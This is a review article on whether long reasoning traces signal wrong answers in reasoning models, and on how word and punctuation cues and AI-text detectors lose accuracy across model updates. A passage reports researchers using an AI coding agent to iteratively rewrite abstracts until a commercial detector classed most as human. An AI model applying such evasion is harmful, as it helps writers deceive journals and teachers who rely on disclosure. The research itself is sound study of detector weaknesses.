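Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually train them by rewarding correct final answers to questions with checkable answers, so raters' taste for long answers has little direct influence on the length of the reasoning. People still interpret that length in two opposite ways. A long reasoning trace (the full text of the steps) may mean that the question was hard and the model took the steps it needed, or that the model went wrong early and kept trying.

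There is some evidence that longer reasoning accompanies wrong answers, and some that it accompanies better ones. *U-Space* (2026) pooled traces from three models and found that the median trace was longer for wrong answers than for right ones on all four benchmarks tested, by a factor of between 1.33 and 4.79. The two groups overlapped so much, though, that the length of a single trace was weak evidence of whether its answer was right. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models did slightly better on that task when they wrote more. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest. This effect was also weak, as only two models had a statistically significant correlation between length and score, and both correlations were below 0.2.

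### Accuracy by length in four models

Which reading is right seems to depend on the model. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, gave four reasoning models 150 problems from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and collected three traces per problem from each model. They sorted each model's 450 traces by length into ten equal groups. DeepSeek-R1 is a very large model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and R1-Distill-7B is a small model trained to imitate its output. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking both come from Alibaba's Qwen team. The table gives each group's accuracy, with the average trace length in words in brackets.

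| Length group | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-7B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 80.0% (141) | 84.4% (188) | 84.4% (538) | 93.3% (483) |
| 2 | 91.1% (192) | 71.1% (298) | 84.4% (709) | 100.0% (652) |
| 3 | 93.3% (246) | 91.1% (599) | 80.0% (835) | 88.9% (1,013) |
| 4 | 93.3% (322) | 84.4% (810) | 93.3% (972) | 77.8% (1,674) |
| 5 | 84.4% (403) | 86.7% (1,006) | 80.0% (1,173) | 75.6% (2,043) |
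| 6 | 84.4% (534) | 68.9% (1,265) | 73.3% (1,467) | 75.6% (2,412) |
| 7 | 84.4% (758) | 73.3% (1,570) | 75.6% (1,877) | 71.1% (2,901) |
| 8 | 80.0% (1,359) | 75.6% (2,146) | 66.7% (2,579) | 75.6% (3,887) |
| 9 | 62.2% (2,580) | 51.1% (3,147) | 66.7% (3,613) | 68.9% (4,961) |
| 10 (longest) | 44.4% (4,525) | 24.4% (4,727) | 73.3% (7,074) | 84.4% (8,898) |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy falls from 93.3% in its best groups to 44.4% in the group with the longest reasoning, and R1-Distill-7B's falls from 91.1% to 24.4%. Qwen3's accuracy falls only from 100% in its best group to 84.4% in its longest, which is higher than in any of the six groups before it.

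Suppose a reviewer flags the longest tenth of each model's traces. Each group holds 45 traces, so the percentages convert into counts.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-7B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in all 450 | 91 (20%) | 130 (29%) | 100 (22%) | 85 (19%) |
| Wrong answers among the 45 flagged | 25 | 34 | 12 | 7 |
| Precision | 56% | 76% | 27% | 16% |
| Recall | 27% | 26% | 12% | 8% |
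| False positive rate | 6% | 3% | 9% | 10% |

More than half of the DeepSeek-R1 answers that the rule flags are wrong, nearly three times the error rate among all the model's answers. On Qwen3, the same rule is slightly worse at finding wrong answers than picking answers at random.

A reviewer is more likely to set a word limit than to recompute the longest tenth of traces for every model. A limit of 3,500 words would flag roughly the longest tenth on DeepSeek-R1, but roughly the longest three tenths on Qwen3, or about 135 traces. About 32 of those 135 have wrong answers, a precision of 24%, compared with 19% for traces picked at random. The reviewer would also have three times as much to read.

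Zhai and colleagues conclude that a very long trace from DeepSeek-R1 or R1-Distill-7B means the model is having difficulty, whereas QwQ and Qwen3 routinely produce long traces. They describe Qwen3's accuracy as essentially flat across lengths, but their figures only partly support this. Qwen3's accuracy was 94% in the three groups with the shortest traces and 74% in the next six. Its answers were therefore more likely to be right when the trace was short, although a very long trace was not a sign of error.

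Overall, length is a modest signal of accuracy on both models, and the difference between them is much smaller than the flagging rule suggests. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the shorter trace about 69% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and about 63% on Qwen3, where chance would be 50%. (These estimates from the table count two traces in the same group as a tie.) The rule fails on Qwen3 because it uses only the end of the length range where the signal is missing.

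### Small groups, a length cap and missing answers

Each group has 45 traces, so one answer changes its accuracy by 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 59% for DeepSeek-R1's longest group and about 71% to 92% for Qwen3's. The true intervals are wider because three traces of the same problem are not independent. In the worst case, a group of 45 is equivalent to only 15 independent observations. The 40-point difference between the two models would then be about two and a half standard errors, which is still unlikely to be chance. The smaller differences in the table could easily be noise.

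The cap on length is more worrying. Zhai and colleagues report that they limited every trace to 8,192 tokens, and a trace that was cut off before its answer would count as wrong. Mathematical text usually takes more than one token per word. At 1.8 tokens per word, DeepSeek-R1's longest group would average about 8,100 tokens, so many of its traces could have hit the cap. But Qwen3's longest group averages 8,898 words, which can't fit into 8,192 tokens. The cap may therefore have applied to some models and not others, which alone could produce a steep drop for DeepSeek-R1 and none for Qwen3.

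The cap probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy had already fallen to 62.2% in the ninth group, where traces averaged 2,580 words, well short of the cap. It is also unclear whether the lengths are in words or tokens. The table above labels them as words, but DeepSeek-R1's averages there come to 1,106, and the study gives its average length as 1,106 tokens in one analysis. If the lengths are in tokens, DeepSeek-R1's longest traces were mostly under the cap, but Qwen3's average is still above it.

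The study's counts of correct answers also differ between tables. Calculating from the length groups gives 365 correct answers out of 450 for Qwen3, but another table lists 314. For R1-Distill-7B, the figures are 320 and 261. The gaps for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ are smaller, at 12 and 18. Qwen3's gap of 51 answers is larger than a whole length group, so the result for its longest traces is less certain than the percentages suggest.

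The groups also mix easy problems with hard ones. Hard problems tend to produce longer traces and more wrong answers, so length could predict errors without adding to what a reviewer would learn from the question. Zhai and colleagues partly address this by comparing traces within each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. When they kept only the DeepSeek-R1 traces no longer than the median for their level, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.6%. But the levels are coarse, and problems within one can still differ considerably in difficulty.

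*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) uses another benchmark, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and places each trace on a scale from the shortest to the longest for the same problem. On that scale, accuracy rises with length and then falls for a Qwen3 model too. This conflicts with the idea that length means little for Qwen3, but Qwen3 includes several models, and the two experiments may have used different ones.

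### Abandoned steps within the same question

The best control for difficulty is to compare many attempts at one question. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 mathematics questions and 198 science questions. They subtracted the average length for each question from the length of each of its traces. A 10,000-character trace would count as +2,000 on a question whose traces average 8,000 characters, but as −2,000 on one whose traces average 12,000. They did the same for correctness, then correlated the two adjusted values.

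For most of the ten models, the shorter of two traces for the same question was more likely to be right. The pattern was clearest on hard mathematics questions. Results were mixed on easier ones, where some of the DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces. Length therefore seems to carry some information beyond the difficulty of the question, but how much depends on the model and the questions.

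Feng and colleagues suspected that length was itself a stand-in for something in the structure of the reasoning. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the ones that belonged to abandoned attempts. Then they calculated

failed-step fraction = number of failed steps / number of all steps

Two 40-step traces may be equally long, but the fraction of failed steps is 0.5 if 20 of the steps belong to abandoned attempts and 0.1 if only 4 do. "Failed" here means only that the model abandoned the attempt, so a trace that proceeds without hesitation to a wrong answer can have a fraction of zero.

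The failed-step fraction predicted correctness better than length did, and its correlation was significant for all ten models on both sets of questions. Feng and colleagues also used it to choose between answers. For each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME competition, they generated 64 traces and kept the one with the lowest fraction, which raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random choice. Keeping the shortest trace gave most models a smaller improvement and did not help the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

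In another experiment, they edited traces that had ended in wrong answers. They cut each trace at an abandoned attempt, then let the model continue with that attempt kept, removed, or replaced by a short summary. Each figure is the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| | Attempt kept | Attempt removed | Attempt summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned attempt | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
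| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned attempt | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first abandoned attempt | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last abandoned attempt | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

They conclude that a failed attempt continues to bias the reasoning after the model has dropped it. The figures fit that conclusion, but part of the gain may come from how the traces were selected. All of these traces were already known to end badly, so restarting from an earlier point should help somewhat, whatever text was removed. Removing an equally long stretch of ordinary steps would have shown how much restarting alone helps. The summaries offer some evidence, because they keep the information and remove most of the text. Summarizing worked almost as well as removal for DeepSeek-R1, but it helped little for the first abandoned attempt in gpt-oss-120B.

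The failed-step fraction is not a surface feature, because a second model has to read the whole trace and decide which attempts failed. This takes more computation than counting words, and the result depends on the second model's judgement and on what the first model writes down. If an update led the first model to leave its false starts out of the trace, the fraction would fall even if the answers were no better.

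### Length as a sign of an unfamiliar problem

The experiments so far use human labels or a model's accuracy to measure how hard a question is. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) chose a task in which they could count the work exactly, finding a route through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. A standard search algorithm called A* solves the maze by exploring cells in order of how promising they look, and they measured difficulty by the number of operations it needs.

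Researchers trained a small model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each training example contained the full record of the A* search for a maze, followed by the route. The model therefore learned to write out a search before giving its answer. If it had really learned the algorithm, it would write a longer trace whenever A* needed more operations.

All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells. On 1,000 new mazes of this kind, the model found a correct route 80% of the time, and the length of its traces visibly followed the length of the A* search. This connection disappeared on mazes generated in the style of an earlier project called Searchformer. Palod and colleagues also tested the model on 100 grids with no walls, and it solved 5. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached the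 limit of 32,000 tokens without giving a valid route.

An empty grid looks trivial to a person, but it was unlike anything in the model's training data. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it requires. Their claim about distance is stronger than the evidence, because the main results are scatter plots without correlation coefficients, and the study compares a handful of maze types without measuring their distance from the training set. The experiment does show that length can follow difficulty closely on familiar problems and stop doing so on unfamiliar ones. The model was tiny and learned by copying searches, so commercial models trained on rewards may behave differently.

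Length also becomes a weaker signal in full-sized models when the questions change. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests how well length separates right answers from wrong ones, using the same measure as the 69% and 63% above. On MATH-500, the figures for eight models range from 84% to 93%. When the researchers applied the relationship fitted on one benchmark to others, the figure dropped by 8 to 22 points for every model, and length transferred worst of all the signals they tested. A length rule calibrated on mathematics may therefore lose much of its value when a reviewer applies it to legal questions, even if the model stays the same.

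A model update can have the same effect even if the questions don't change. If the new version was trained on many more problems of a certain type, its reasoning traces on them may get shorter, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the problems are less difficult when the model is just more familiar with them.

### Rewards that ignore length

Zhai and colleagues also measured how much of each correct trace was necessary to reach the right answer. They cut the trace after each step, made the model answer immediately, and noted the earliest cut that gave the right answer. They counted every later step as redundant. Between 61% and 93% of steps were redundant, depending on the model and the benchmark. One DeepSeek-R1 trace took 86 steps to find where log x² is defined, although the first step was enough. In another, on converting numbers between bases, all 45 steps were necessary.

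These figures probably overstate the waste. The measurement starts after the first step, so it doesn't show how often the model would have been right with no reasoning. A correct answer at one cut may also turn wrong at the next, in which case the later steps did affect the answer. And when GPT-4o-mini, a model without reasoning training, answered from the same shortened traces, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%. The redundant steps are also hard to spot. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same number. This cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate number before the final calculation.

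They explain the redundancy with a theorem. In their simplified picture, a problem requires K successful steps. At each point the model can attempt a step, which succeeds with probability p, write something that makes no progress, or stop and answer. Training maximises

J = P(at least K successes) − λ × E(T)

where E(T) is the expected number of steps before the model stops and λ is a penalty per step. A reward for correct answers alone means λ = 0. The theorem states that in this case no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal. The argument is that any trace that ends has some chance of having failed at every attempt. A strategy that carries on in those cases until it has K successes is certain to be right, so it does better.

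The proof has a gap. With K = 3 and p = 0.5, a model that attempts steps until three have succeeded needs six attempts on average and is always right, so it is optimal with a finite expected length, contrary to the theorem. The proof doesn't cover this strategy because its calculation of the chance of failure assumes that the decision to stop is independent of which attempts succeeded. The conclusion does follow if the model can't detect which attempts succeeded. The probability that it has reached three successes is then 66% after 6 attempts, 95% after 10 and 99.98% after 20, so another attempt always raises the probability.

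Real models are probably somewhere in between, since they can detect some of their mistakes. A more defensible version of the result is that a reward for correct answers alone never favors stopping, and favors continuing whenever the answer might still be wrong. That explains why long traces are common, but it doesn't explain why they signal errors on DeepSeek-R1 and not on Qwen3, since the theorem applies to both.

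Developers can make length matter by setting λ above zero, which changes what a long trace indicates. Suppose a model can detect how hard a problem is but not whether its attempts succeed, and that both problems below need three successes. The table shows the number of attempts that maximises J, followed by the chance of a correct answer.

| Penalty per step | Easier problem (p = 0.5) | Harder problem (p = 0.1) |
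|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01 | 12 attempts, 98% | 47 attempts, 86% |
| λ = 0.03 | 10 attempts, 95% | 0 attempts, 0% |

With the small penalty, the longer trace belongs to the harder problem and is more likely to end in a wrong answer. With the larger one, no attempt at the harder problem earns enough reward to offset the penalty, so the best strategy is to stop at once, and a reviewer who had been flagging long traces would have to flag short ones instead. The numbers are invented and real training won't find the optimum so exactly, but a partial version of this pattern does occur. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes experiments by Shojaee and colleagues in which models wrote more as problems became more complex, but beyond a certain point wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

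Some developers also let users set a model's reasoning effort. Trace length then depends partly on that setting, so a rule calibrated at one setting needs checking at the others. Feng and colleagues ran the gpt-oss models only at medium effort, so their results for those models may not hold at low or high effort.

A length penalty that suits one problem may also be wrong for another. *O1-Pruner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to reason more briefly, reports that shorter solutions were more accurate on average. But on individual problems, accuracy could be highest among the short, medium or long solutions.

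### From one version to the next

None of the studies described here measures how length relates to correctness in successive versions of the same model, which is what a reviewer facing an update would most like to know. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 differ in developer, size and training, so comparing them shows only that a long trace can mean different things in different models. QwQ and Qwen3, the closest pair in the table, come from the same team, and the rule worked poorly on both.

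In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the January and May 2025 versions of DeepSeek-R1 on 200 proof problems. An automated judge accepted 14% of the January version's proofs and 37% of the May version's. But they reported reasoning lengths only for the January version, so we can't tell whether length became a better or worse guide to errors. For that version and three other models, they found no clear relationship between average length and accuracy across branches of mathematics.

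There is better evidence that training changes the length itself. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which a model's outputs got shorter and then longer during a single run of reinforcement learning. Two versions of the model taken from different points in such a run would have different typical lengths, so a word-count threshold set on one would be wrong for the other.

Reasoning length and accuracy don't always change together. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) reports on a series of models made by merging parameters in different proportions. Over part of the series, the average reasoning length on a summarising task fell from 1,923 to 1,137 tokens while the score rose from 89.0 to 92.4. Merging changed the models in other ways too, so the shorter reasoning may not have caused the improvement. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), researchers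 rewarded Qwen3 models directly for longer reasoning. Length changed a great deal, but accuracy rose on some questions, fell on others, and hardly changed on the hardest and easiest ones.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning training changes the connection between length and correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites another 2026 study which found that length becomes a useful signal only after such training. The citing paper's researchers preregistered a prediction that the connection would be stronger in reasoning models, but their results did not support it. On MATH-500, length separated right from wrong answers about equally well in models with and without reasoning training, at 87% and 88% on average. The researchers attribute the strength of the signal to the task, which has to produce answers of widely varying length.

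Even if reasoning length still correlates with difficulty or error after an update, traces of the same length may come from different computations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) compared reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training. They tracked each model's internal activity as a path and measured how directly it ran from start to finish. Because longer traces give less direct paths almost automatically, the researchers adjusted for length. After this adjustment, the reasoning models' paths became more direct as programming problems got harder, with a median correlation of 0.41, while the other models showed almost no relationship (−0.04). The contrast was much weaker in mathematics and nearly absent in logic puzzles.

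*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) suggests that training a model under strong pressure to write less might also take away its opportunities to check its work and recover from mistakes, even if its accuracy on ordinary problems stays the same. The paper does not test this. If the suggestion is right, a reviewer who saw shorter traces and unchanged accuracy after an update could wrongly conclude that the model had only cut unnecessary words.

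## Vocabulary and punctuation as signs of machine writing

Readers usually count the words in an answer to judge whether it is right, but they look for "delve" or an em dash mostly to judge whether a language model wrote the text. Authorship and quality are separate, since a researcher may use a model to make a sound but clumsy abstract readable, and plenty of people write bad abstracts unaided. Authorship still matters to a teacher marking an essay, or to a journal that asks authors to disclose their use of AI.

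### Excess words in scientific abstracts

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, certain words suddenly became common in scientific papers, most famously "delve". Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues used such words to estimate how many authors were using language models, in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025). *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) cites their estimate that language models were used in at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and in about 40% for some combinations of country and field.

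An estimate of this kind compares a word's frequency with the frequency expected from earlier years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word appeared in 0.1% of abstracts every year before ChatGPT and in 2.5% of abstracts in 2024. If nothing else made the word more popular, models account for the extra 2.4 percentage points. Many abstracts written with a model don't contain the word, so the true share of such abstracts must be higher, and the published figure is a minimum.

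A word that models overuse can be a precise signal with poor recall. Suppose the word appears in 2.5% of abstracts, up from 0.1% before models were available, and models helped with 20% of abstracts. An editor who flagged every abstract containing the word would be right about 96% of the time (2.4 out of 2.5) but would catch only about 12% of the model-assisted abstracts (2.4 out of 20). If the next model drops the word and its frequency falls to 0.2%, the excess shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.1. An estimate of model use based on that word would then fall too, even if twice as many authors were using models.

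The method also assumes that human vocabulary would have kept following its earlier trend. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) calibrated a related word-frequency method on human writing from 2010 and tested it on abstracts from the preprint site arXiv. The method attributed 2.3% of the sentences in human abstracts from 2010 to language models, and 15.1% of those from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Researchers would normally calibrate on more recent text, so the error in published estimates is probably much smaller. But any method that treats new writing habits as a sign of machine writing will attribute some changes in human style to machines.

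### Which habits replaced "delve" and the em dash

In July 2026 The Economist published a comparison of its own articles with versions written by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The Hindustan Times reprinted it as *How to spot AI writing*. The journalists gave each model a summary of an article and asked it to write the full version without searching the web. The comparison covered 55,940 sentences. They also compared the machine texts with American newspapers and popular novels.

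The models no longer used "delve", and "tapestry" had become rarer. They overused longer, plainer words such as "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences", though some of this vocabulary may have come from the AI-generated summaries. They also wrote long sentences with few commas and hardly any parentheses. ChatGPT had put an em dash in almost every sentence until shortly before the comparison, but it now used markedly fewer than human writers. Claude was the only model that used more than human writers.

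The marketing firm Graphite, which sells search-optimisation services, published *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) in September 2026. The study compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. It also used a set of well-known AI words, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than human writers.

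The em dash is therefore now a sign of human writing rather than of OpenAI's models. If people and Astra each write half of a text collection, about 89% of the em dashes will be in the human half (1 out of 1.12). With an older model that used five em dashes for every human one (an invented rate), the human half would contain only 17%. A teacher who still treats the em dash as a sign of machine writing would now mostly suspect students who had written their own essays.

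The Economist and Druck agree about ChatGPT's em dashes and the decline of the famous words, but they disagree about Claude, whose em-dash rate Druck puts close to the human one. The Economist used its own prose as the baseline, while Graphite used online articles, and the Claude versions may also have differed. The Economist also concluded that machine prose becomes more human with every update. Druck's data support this for Claude Opus 5 compared with Opus 4, but Astra's overall choice of words was further from human writing than that of the much older GPT-4.1.

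Druck found about 3,700 words and patterns that Astra overused, slightly more than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of all the habits found in either model, only 45% appeared in both. If Sol had about 3,600, roughly 1,400 of Astra's were new. Sol wrote "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Astra also used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people do. Graphite stands to gain from publicity for such lists, but it has published the articles and counts, so others can check them.

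Punctuation never identified all models equally well. In a small check by Nakajima and Mizuno, GPT-5 added em dashes to 13 of the 40 abstracts it rewrote, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick added them to none. Publishing and indexing systems also change punctuation. In the study's human abstracts, they had turned dashes into pairs of hyphens and curved quotation marks into straight ones. A detector trained on the raw files could have learned to recognise a journal's typesetting instead of a machine's writing, so the researchers first converted all the text to the same plain characters.

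### Removing, editing out and replacing a cue

A cue can disappear because developers remove it, because writers edit it out, or because a new version happens to write differently. Both comparisons used unedited model output, so editing by writers can't explain their findings that "delve" and the em dash declined. In published papers, a fall in the frequency of "delve" could mean that the models changed, that authors learned to delete the word, or both.

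It is less certain whether OpenAI removed the em dash on purpose. Linguist Tommie Juzek, quoted in The Economist, points out that models learn from human feedback and drop what people dislike. That could happen without anyone at the company deciding to reduce dashes. But a rate 88% below the human one suggests strong pressure against them, because a model that merely stopped favouring the dash would probably end up near the human rate. If readers disliked the dash because it gave machine text away, a published list of telltale words may not stay useful for long either.

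Training can also give models new habits by accident. Druck mentions that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 wrote about goblins too often for this reason. A reader who noticed could have used goblins as a sign of machine writing for a few months. This kind of change between versions is distribution shift, and the remedy is to study the new version and make a new list of signs.

Writers can edit out the signs on a list, so a new list helps only until they read it. Ren and colleagues automated this evasion. They had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, write instructions for disguising machine text, check which rewrites a detector classified as human, and revise the instructions. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 96% of the ordinary machine-written abstracts but only 27% of the disguised ones. The disguised abstracts generally kept their original content.

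Editing by hand has a smaller effect. For *LLMTrace* (2025), Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues trained two detectors to mark the machine-written passages in a text. The detectors marked 56% and 60% of the passages accurately where a model had filled gaps in human writing, and 48% and 36% where human editors had revised machine text.

### Detectors trained on earlier versions

A detector learns many small differences between human and machine text from examples, so it doesn't depend on one famous word. Institutions already act on its results. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used the detector Pangram to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review.

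Nakajima and Mizuno measured how new models affect detectors. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, before any author could have used ChatGPT. Twenty-three model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, each reduced every abstract to its key points and expanded those points into a new abstract. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts, using papers not used in training. The training data came from four selections of rewrites, which imitate different ways of maintaining a detector.

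| Training data | Situation | Recall on the version screened |
|---|---|---|
| The version itself | Full access to the model being screened | Median 99.9% |
| The version and the vendor's earlier ones | Retraining as soon as a model appears | Median 99.3% |
| The vendor's earlier versions only | New text arrives before any training data | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
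| The vendor's earliest version only | No maintenance | At most 0.6% for GPT-5 and later (trained on GPT-4); 86% for Qwen3.8 (trained on Qwen2.5) |

The third row shows the usual situation of a journal just after a model release. Its detector would have kept working for most releases, but it would have failed on GPT-5 and almost completely on Muse-Glimmer, the first model with open weights in Meta's new Muse family. Meta's detector had caught 99.2% on Llama 4 Maverick, one version earlier, so an audit of that model would not have revealed the problem.

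The narrow training data partly explains the Muse-Glimmer result. The detector was trained on only three Llama models, the latest of them 16 months older than Muse-Glimmer. A detector trained on all 22 earlier versions from the three vendors caught 42.5% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with 3.8% for the Llama-only detector. Adding the other vendors' earlier models to the training data left recall for GPT-5 at about 27%. The detectors still missed many rewrites when the researchers loosened the threshold to allow 5% of human abstracts to be flagged. Recall rose to 57.9% for GPT-5 and only 14.0% for Muse-Glimmer.

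To check that the collapse was not peculiar to one type of detector, Nakajima and Mizuno repeated the test with a simpler one based only on word frequencies. It gives each sentence the score

score = Σ ln(p_AI / p_H) over the words present + Σ ln((1 − p_AI) / (1 − p_H)) over the words absent

where p_AI and p_H are the shares of machine and human sentences that contained the word in the training data. Suppose "delve" appeared in 2% of machine sentences and 0.1% of human ones. Its presence adds ln(20), or about 3.0, to the score, and its absence subtracts about 0.02. If the next model stops using the word, the detector still gives it the same weight, but the 3.0 almost never comes up for a machine text. A human author who happens to write "delve" still gets it. Trained on earlier versions only, this detector caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

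The collapse also appeared when the researchers used two other rewriting prompts. One asked the models only to improve clarity and coherence. This light polishing was harder to detect even for detectors trained on the right version, which caught a median of 75.9%, compared with 97.3% for the original prompt with the same amount of data.

These results are for English abstracts from one journal, and the detectors had an unusual advantage because they were trained on the same kind of text they classified. The study did not include Claude or Gemini.

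### Vocabulary distance as a warning

Some model versions are similar enough that a detector trained on one can catch text from another, but a shared vendor is a poor predictor of this similarity. A detector trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from the same month. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, although both are OpenAI models. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions did no better at catching GPT-4's rewrites, so a journal that retrains its detector only on new models can lose the ability to catch text from older ones, which some authors still use.

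Nakajima and Mizuno compared these results with the difference in vocabulary between each pair of versions. They counted how often each word appeared in a version's rewrites, turned the counts into shares, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Here P and Q are the word shares of the two versions, and M is their average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each word's share in P by log₂(share in P / share in M) and adds up the results. JSD is 0 if each word has the same share in both versions and 1 if the versions have no words in common.

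In an invented two-word vocabulary, one version (P) writes "crucial" 60% of the time and "important" 40%, and the other (Q) does the reverse. Their average, M, is 50% for each word. KL(P, M) is 0.6 × log₂(1.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.8), or about 0.03. KL(Q, M) is the same, so JSD, the average of the two, is also about 0.03. If the shares are 80% and 20%, JSD rises to about 0.28.

Across the 253 pairs of versions, the rank correlation between JSD and average recall was −0.85, so the further apart two vocabularies were, the worse detection transferred. It was −0.92 for pairs from the same vendor and −0.74 for pairs from different vendors. It was still −0.80 after adjusting for the time between releases, the vendor and the length of the rewrites. The detectors failed on Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5, the two versions furthest from their nearest predecessor at the same vendor.

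A journal could calculate this distance on the day a new model is released. It needs only the model's rewrites of some old abstracts. Those are machine-written by definition, so nobody has to determine which real submissions are. Testing whether a model's answers are correct has no such shortcut, because a person must judge each answer.

However, these results don't establish a distance above which detectors are likely to fail. A rank correlation only orders the pairs, and two collapses are too few to set a threshold. Vocabulary might also change together with sentence structure or something else that the detectors rely on more. A large distance is a good reason to test a detector on the new version, though a small distance is only weak evidence that the test is unnecessary.

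### Combining detectors for many versions

A journal that has rewrites from every version can still combine its detectors badly. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran all 23 specialised detectors together and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught at least 98.6% of the rewrites by every version, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, that figure would be 1 − 0.99²³, or 20.6%. The actual figure is lower because some human abstracts set off several detectors, but it rose with almost every detector added.

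They also trained one pooled detector on a mixture of rewrites from all 23 versions. It flagged 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of rewrites, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. They had kept the amount of training data fixed, so only about 138 of the detector's 3,164 machine examples came from Muse-Glimmer. When they trained it on all the available rewrites, it still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's on average, and anywhere from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how the papers were divided between training and testing.

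Running all 23 detectors with one common threshold is a better compromise. The researchers converted each detector's score into a percentile among human abstracts, took each abstract's highest percentile, and set the threshold so that about 1% of human abstracts exceeded it. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 invented submissions, 800 written by people and 200 rewritten by Muse-Glimmer. The last row shows Pangram, which the study also tested.

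| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Rewrites caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, trained on Meta's earlier versions | 8 | 8 | about 50% | 4% |
| 23 detectors, separate thresholds | 95 | 197 | 67% | 99% |
| 23 detectors, common threshold | 9 | 167 | 95% | 84% |
| One pooled detector | 6 | 132 | 95% | 66% |
| Pangram | 0 | 40 | nearly 100% | 20% |

With separate thresholds, 95 authors would have to defend text they wrote themselves. The common threshold reduces that to nine and still catches more rewrites than the pooled detector, though the journal has to train another detector for every model release. The best screen also depends on how much harm a false accusation does compared with an undisclosed rewrite, which these numbers don't measure.

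### Pangram before and after an update

Ren and colleagues tested the AI-text detector Pangram shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026. They had GPT-5.4 and several older models rewrite the same 100 human abstracts. Pangram recognised nearly all the older models' rewrites and made no mistakes on the human abstracts, but it labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's rewrites as fully or partly machine-written. With 100 abstracts, the margin of error is about nine points either way, which is too small to explain the drop. Pangram's developer reported 99.5% recall on GPT-5.4 at about the same time. Ren and colleagues can't explain the difference but suggest that text length or their choice of prompt and abstracts may have contributed.

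In May, Pangram released version 3.3.2, which had significantly higher recall on the same GPT-5.4 abstracts. The researchers presume that the company had added GPT-5.4's output to the training data. If so, retraining worked. But for about two months before the release, a journal using Pangram could have missed most abstracts written with OpenAI's newest model, even though the detector still performed excellently on those written with older models.

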